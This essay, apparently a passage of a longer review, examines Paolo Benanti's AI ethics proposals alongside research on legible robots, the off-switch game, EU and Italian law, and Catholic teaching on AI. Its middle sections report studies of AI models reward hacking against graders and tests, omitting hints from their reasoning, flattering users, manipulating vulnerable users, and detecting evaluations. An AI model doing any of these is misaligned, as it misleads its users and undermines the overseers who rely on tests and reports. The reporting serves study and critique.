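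In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that people trusted a robot more and felt more comfortable working with it when its movements were predictable and legible. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one hides it.

A chatbot has no arm to watch. The nearest equivalent is the written reasoning many models produce before they answer, but it can leave out a good deal. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

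### Machines that have to learn what people want

The vacuum cleaner resembles an example in a well-known textbook. If engineers reward a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again, indefinitely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a different model, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. The robot should learn to help the human get what they want, rather than simply adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees somebody go for coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to bring them coffee.

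In their small numerical example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.52 and she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The hint gives her a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

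This adds to Benanti's idea of intuition, which leaves all the work to the machine. People who know that a machine is learning from them can teach it, even if doing so leaves them slightly worse off. But the model has only one human, and Benanti's robot is supposed to respect the priorities of everyone in the room. If one person wants to sleep and another is allergic to dust, "priority of the person" does not specify which person.

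*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, 2017) also showed when a robot has reason to let people stop it. Suppose the robot thinks that vacuuming now is equally likely to be worth 2 or −3 to the family. Going ahead is worth −0.5 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Letting the family decide is worth 1 on average, because the robot then vacuums only when it helps. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the family wants, and shrinks if they often decide badly.

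Developers mostly train today's AI models more crudely, by rewarding outputs that score well, and the models sometimes raise their score in ways that defeat the user's purpose. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When the task was to speed up a calculation, o3 found and returned the answer that the grading program had already computed. When asked afterwards whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times, so it could recognise that the cheating went against what the user wanted.

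*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, isolates the problem by altering programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring what the user asked for. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

Some developers now have written rules about this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI revised it in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the other values. Under the revision, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. This is close to Benanti's adequacy of goals. One large difference is that OpenAI sets firm boundaries users cannot override, so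 users' goals take priority only within the company's limits.

### When adapting to people harms them

Benanti's requirements can conflict, and adaptability causes most of the conflicts. A car that drives differently for each passenger is harder for other drivers to predict. A machine that anticipates what workers want has to observe them closely, which many workers would resent.

Flattery is a more serious problem, because a machine that adapts to people's feelings can tell them what they like to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the updated model praised users indiscriminately and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions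 and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

Adapting to individuals can make matters worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily have missed the manipulation.

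Benanti can fairly answer that his article asks machines to respect people's emotional nature, not to please them, and that manipulation violates a person's dignity. But engineers need something to measure, and satisfaction is far easier to measure than dignity. The code also lacks a rule for cases where what a person wants now differs from what is good for them, when respect and flattery require different actions.

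European law has since restricted part of what Benanti proposed. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025. It also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A factory robot may therefore slow down to prevent an accident when a worker looks frightened, but its maker could not sell it for reading workers' moods to improve teamwork.

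### Certifying the machines

Benanti does not want to rely on manufacturers' good intentions, so he proposes verification algorithms that measure how well a machine meets each of the four requirements. Independent certification bodies would run them and vouch for the results, within a framework provided by the government. His model is the CE marking that machines need for sale in the European single market, which Italy introduced for machines with decree 459 of 1996. Either the manufacturer issues the marking or an official body checks the machine. Benanti thinks fixed standards are not enough for machines that adapt, so the certifier needs algorithms that can assess them intelligently.

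A certifier could start using the legibility formula immediately. It would find a passenger's sense of being respected much harder to measure, and any score it invented would give developers a new target to train for. The machine may also behave differently when it is being examined. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If the machine continues to learn after the examination, the certificate also no longer fully describes it.

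Part of the proposal is nevertheless becoming law. A 2023 EU regulation replaces the old rules on machinery from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, machines with some autonomy will have to communicate what they are about to do in a way that operators understand. An outside body will have to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. The communication requirement closely resembles Benanti's intelligibility, but roboticists had been working on the problem for years, and there is no sign that legislators took the idea from him.

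### Companies, questions and laws

In the article, Benanti uses "governance" to mean the steering of technology by institutions, rules and company practices. He thinks ignorance of AI among the people in charge is more dangerous than AI itself, and that ethical proposals are a *flatus vocis*, a mere breath of the voice, without an institution strong enough to enforce them. He believes moral theologians should keep asking what a technology does to human beings rather than try to supply technical solutions.

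Reviewers report that the fourth chapter makes three practical proposals: a list of eighteen questions, an "ethics manager" inside the company, and five principles from Thomas Cummings and Christopher Worley. *Organization Development and Change*, their textbook for managers, divides leading change into five activities: motivating people, creating a vision, gaining political support, managing the transition and sustaining momentum. These are sensible ways to carry out a decision, but they do not help anyone make it. A hospital could follow all five and still replace its doctors with a program that Benanti would deplore.

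The questions and the ethics manager are more useful, provided somebody has to answer the questions and the manager can stop a project. European data protection law sets a precedent by forbidding companies to dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, but an ethics manager has no such protection. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

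The AI Act is more specific about the role of people. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those courts use to assess facts or employers use to choose staff. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

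The act also adopts the CE marking, but for most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, without the independent check that Benanti wanted. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but awareness may not help much. The Pakistani doctors who followed a chatbot's planted errors had already received 20 hours of training.

Italy passed Law 132 of 2025 ahead of the European timetable. The law, in force since 10 October of that year, leaves to judges every decision on how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. In medicine, AI may support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the doctor must always make the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. For courts and hospitals, these rules come very close to Benanti's priority of the person. However, they do not require judges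 to form a view before seeing a program's output, or hospitals to give doctors enough time to disagree with that output.

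## How Italy received the book and what Benanti made of its ideas

The Italian law of 2025 resembles Benanti's rules, but the book had received only a few reviews. Stucchi and Re wrote about it online in January 2019. Markus Krienke reviewed it in 2020 for *Studia Patavina*, a theological journal in Padua. In 2021, Lodigiani reviewed it in *Il Ticino*, the weekly of the diocese of Pavia, and the evangelical theologian Leonardo De Chirico reviewed it in *Studi di teologia*.

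### A friendly reception in a small circle

Krienke makes the largest claim for the book. He recommends it to scholars of Catholic social teaching, the doctrine on work, property and the state that popes have developed since 1891, and he thinks this teaching must rework its principles. Subsidiarity, for example, holds that a higher authority should leave decisions to the smallest community able to make them. Popes framed it with families, towns and states in mind, and it is not obvious how it applies when a town rents a program from a foreign company to decide who gets housing.

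De Chirico fairly calls the book accessible and popular in style. His complaint about a missing account of sin concerns a book by Gianni Manzone, not Benanti's. Lodigiani mentions a reprint, so there was still some demand after three years, though the reprint may have been small.

Much of this praise comes from people who share Benanti's religious concerns. The reviews also come from publishers' press files, and publishers have little reason to include unfavorable reviews. No computer scientist, secular philosopher or national newspaper seems to have reviewed the book, so his weaker technical claims, such as that correlation predicts well enough without a theory, apparently went unchallenged.

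Scholars have taken more interest in *algoretica*, or algor-ethics, a word that Benanti promoted at about the same time. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), on the programs that choose what people see online, takes the concept from his 2023 article rather than the book. The word is also used by people who are not his natural allies. Lombardi Vallauri, a retired philosopher of law whom the Catholic University in Milan dropped in 1998 over his unorthodox views, uses it in *Algoretica e Informatica giuridica* (2022) to introduce his reflections on law and computing.

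### Making good and evil computable

Benanti had used the word "algoretica" in the title of another short book of 2018, *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia*. He gave it its boldest meaning in October 2019, when he called in the magazine of the *Corriere della Sera* for a way to make judgments of good and evil computable.

The demand is surprising from someone who had just argued that data never fully captures reality. If a patient's file omits what matters most to her, no calculation based on that file can recover it.

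In January 2024 Benanti replaced Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, as head of the government's commission on AI and journalism. Andrea Capocci, writing in the left-wing newspaper *il manifesto*, described Benanti's attitude to AI as critical but open, and called making good and evil computable his "vasto programma" ("vast programme"). The phrase comes from a reply attributed to Charles de Gaulle when he heard a call for death to all idiots, and Italians rarely mean it as a compliment. Academics shared the article on Nexa, a mailing list about the internet and society. *padre Benanti sostituisce Amato alla commissione algoritmi* (Beppe, 2024) is a reply on that list to a message that quoted the article.

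Whether the plan contradicts the book depends on what "computable" means. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients. The bed would raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival from 50% to 70%, and a 70-year-old's from 30% to 80%. If they survive, the younger patient can expect to live another 50 years and the older another 12.

| Patient | Gain in chance of survival | Years of life if saved | Expected years gained |
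|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 20 points | 50 | 10 |
| Aged 70 | 50 points | 12 | 6 |

A program gives the bed to the older patient if the hospital tells it to save as many lives as possible, and to the younger one if the goal is to save as many years of life as possible. Both rules are computable, and people can add limits, such as a ban on considering a patient's income, but nothing in the table shows which rule is right. Benanti's plan is feasible if he wants programs to apply moral judgments that people have already made, and engineers do this every day. If he wants programs to make the judgments, he has given up the argument of his book.

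In *L'algoretica*, Mingo asks whether machines will be able to tell good from evil and bear responsibility themselves. Under the modest reading, they need to do neither. The hospital that chose the rule is responsible for the result, and the program that multiplies 20% by 50 years is no more responsible for it than a pocket calculator would be.

Benanti's 2023 article does not address the tension directly, but it contains material for a reply. He wants algor-ethics to supply "ethical guardrails" and leaves the choice of goals to human beings. Guardrails only have to mark limits, so an incomplete picture of the world may be enough to build them. His account of language also supports this reply. Words such as "anger" and "trust", he writes, name a few points in a continuous emotional experience, and people use the same imperfect tool to write laws. A speed limit of 50 km/h does not fully describe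 careful driving, but it saves lives. A computable rule could likewise be useful without being a complete account of the good.

His 2020 remark about doctors who disagree over treatment also fits the modest reading, since it allows for questions with more than one acceptable answer.

Benanti has also proposed giving machines a kind of doubt as a safeguard. Whenever a machine cannot be sure that it is protecting a human value, it should call a person. This agrees with the off-switch game, where the robot defers because it is uncertain. But the machine estimates its uncertainty from the same incomplete data, so this safeguard covers only the gaps it can detect and does not fully answer the book's objection, which was about everything the data leaves out. Suppose the 70-year-old has signed a refusal of artificial ventilation and nobody has entered it in the system. The program will be just as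 confident as before, and the missing refusal will not prompt it to call anyone.

Another problem is whose values the machine should compute. *Beyond Algorethics* criticises the philosopher Iason Gabriel for basing AI alignment on consensus instead of objective principles, because systems might then behave inconsistently across the world. In the hospital example, one country might agree to count lives and another to count years. As a Catholic moral theologian, Benanti can believe that some principles are objectively true. But companies and governments that do not share his theology still have to be persuaded to adopt them, so he needs consensus too.

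### The Rome Call

He got much of it in February 2020, when the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. *Perché leggere il libro di padre Benanti* (2026), a blog post for HuffPost's Italian edition, lists the Call among the Vatican projects that Benanti helped shape. Representatives of Judaism and Islam joined the Call in January 2023. Benanti's 2023 article began as a talk at an event for the three religions.

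The signatories commit to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call defines algor-ethics as the ethical use of AI according to these principles. This is a much weaker idea than computable good and evil, and much easier for signatories to accept.

It is also harder to use because, as *Beyond Algorethics* points out, turning the principles into concrete design methods is a serious challenge. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, ProPublica and the company could each have invoked impartiality, so an engineer who has signed the Rome Call still does not know whose kind of fairness to program.

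The Rome Call is voluntary, and no independent body checks whether the signatories' products comply. In 2017 Benanti wanted certification bodies to do this, so the Call is weak by his own standard. The binding rules came from the European Union, though the Call's defenders could say, perhaps rightly, that companies had to accept some common vocabulary before anyone could hold them to it.

### From the machine to its owners

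Pianca (2023) has a more basic objection to attributing an ethics to algorithms. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, whereas a computer program is something that people apply. A procedure for sorting a list, for example, is the same whether a librarian uses it for books or a hospital for patients. Pianca argues that confusing algorithms with programs makes the attempt to give algorithms an ethics insufficient and dubious.

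Benanti now makes a similar point in an interview with Navalpotro in *Paolo Benanti* (2026). He imagines a factory that uses deep learning, a form of machine learning whose results are hard to explain, to pick out mouldy coffee beans. At worst, the factory throws away some good beans. But a hospital could use the same kind of algorithm to decide which emergency patient a doctor sees first. Benanti concludes that the problem lies in where society uses the algorithm, and that this has become a question of social justice more than of technology.

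The example of the coffee beans fits the 2018 book, which was also about which decisions to delegate. But social justice raises questions the book had treated more lightly, such as who profits from the delegation and who can refuse it. Benanti now expects AI to threaten well-paid office jobs before manual ones, because a machine that calculates is cheap and a robotic hand that can stir coffee costs at least €150,000. He thinks the resulting tension could damage democracy if politicians manage this badly. In 2017 he had described the same change mainly as a partnership between human and machine.

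He also rejects a moratorium on AI as unworkable, because too much money is at stake and China and the United States do not trust each other enough. He therefore looks for ways to govern the companies while they continue to develop AI.

*La nuova logica del dominio* ("The new logic of domination"), which Laterza published in 2026, is his fullest treatment of their power. This time national newspapers covered the book. Maffettone praised it as of real general interest in *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, published in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, but he is hardly a detached judge, since he had written a book with Benanti two years earlier. Gaggi (2026) reviewed it favourably in the *Corriere della Sera*, in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*. The HuffPost post includes praise from the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. All three pieces come from the new publisher's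 press file, so the warning about the earlier reviews also applies here.

Benanti has kept the foundation of his earlier work. Maffettone finds the techno-human condition in the new book, together with Scheler, Gehlen and the idea that tools express a human surplus. Benanti's earlier distrust of calculation had already reappeared in *Noi e la macchina* (2024), which he wrote with Maffettone. According to the publisher's description of that book, turning humanity's problems into numbers does not solve them. Benanti also keeps algor-ethics, though according to Gaggi it is now up to politics to get ethics into "the heart of every algorithm".

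The main change is that Benanti feared dataism in 2018, but in 2026 he fears the companies that own the computers, which can shape people's decisions whether or not anybody believes in dataism. He borrows from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought that power had spread beyond the factories, prisons and psychiatric hospitals where Michel Foucault had studied it. A delivery app, for example, tracks a courier through the whole city, whereas a foreman could supervise workers only inside the factory.

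Benanti's writing on cars shows the difference between the two periods. In 2017 he wanted a self-driving car to suit its passenger. According to Maffettone, the new book says that instead of buying the car itself, people will buy a licence to use it, which comes with the software. The company can change the terms of that licence even if the car drives considerately.

This repairs a weakness in the 2018 rule that the person has priority over the algorithm. The head of a technology company is also a person, so she satisfies the rule even when she sets a program's goals to suit her shareholders. Benanti now addresses the missing question of which people have the power to set those goals.

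Some of Benanti's claims go too far. According to Maffettone, he concludes that a movement to democratise information has produced the greatest concentration of power in human history. Technology companies have enormous influence, but they cannot conscript or imprison people, as many governments have done. Gaggi takes a more careful comparison from the book, that IBM's mainframes once controlled only the operations of businesses and governments, while today's platforms control basic parts of daily life for billions of people.

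In *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti*, published in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Benanti (2026) argues that the technology industry uses the words "democratisation", "decentralisation" and "free speech" to escape democratic control. Free speech, for instance, began as a limit on governments, but companies now invoke it against elected parliaments that want to regulate them, while escaping any duty to moderate what they publish.

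As evidence on decentralisation, he says that a thousand wallet addresses control 40% of all Bitcoin, a currency advertised as having no centre. The figure closely resembles a 2017 Bloomberg estimate. Addresses are a poor guide to owners, because an exchange may hold the coins of many thousands of customers at one address and a rich investor may use hundreds. The figure therefore does not measure how unequally Bitcoin is owned, though ownership may well be very unequal.

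He proposes institutions that can check private power, which is more realistic than waiting for companies to become virtuous. But the concerns of the 2018 book still matter, because the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study might have lost the habit of looking carefully just as fast if the state had owned their AI program.

### The encyclical

The reworking of social teaching that Krienke wanted came closer in 2026. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentazione della Lettera Enciclica “Magnifica Humanitas” del Santo Padre Leone XIV* (2026). That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the letter on workers with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching.

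Spuntoni (2026), in *Non c'è progresso senza cura della dignità umana. Ecco l'enciclica*, summarises the encyclical's central idea as the use of human dignity as the standard for directing technical progress towards the common good. In Famiglia Cristiana's *L'IA secondo la Chiesa*, Monsignor Christian Barone, who works on AI and employment at the Vatican, explains the encyclical in terms of the risks of delegating to machines, the opportunities for medicine and the need for human control. Benanti was already addressing all of these themes in 2018.

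The resemblance does not prove that Benanti influenced the encyclical. Leo opens with the tower of Babel, which also gave Benanti the title of a recent book, *Il crollo di Babele*, but Leo could have taken the story directly from Genesis. Benanti did advise Leo's predecessor, Francis, on AI, so the Vatican knew his ideas. *Perché leggere il libro di padre Benanti* makes the more modest claim that Benanti's new book complements the encyclical by explaining how computational power works.

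Four days after the Vatican presented the letter, Benanti commented on it in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to HuffPost, he believes AI has given the Church a new mission, to teach people what deserves to be believed. In January he had told Navalpotro that Catholic social teaching offers questions rather than answers.
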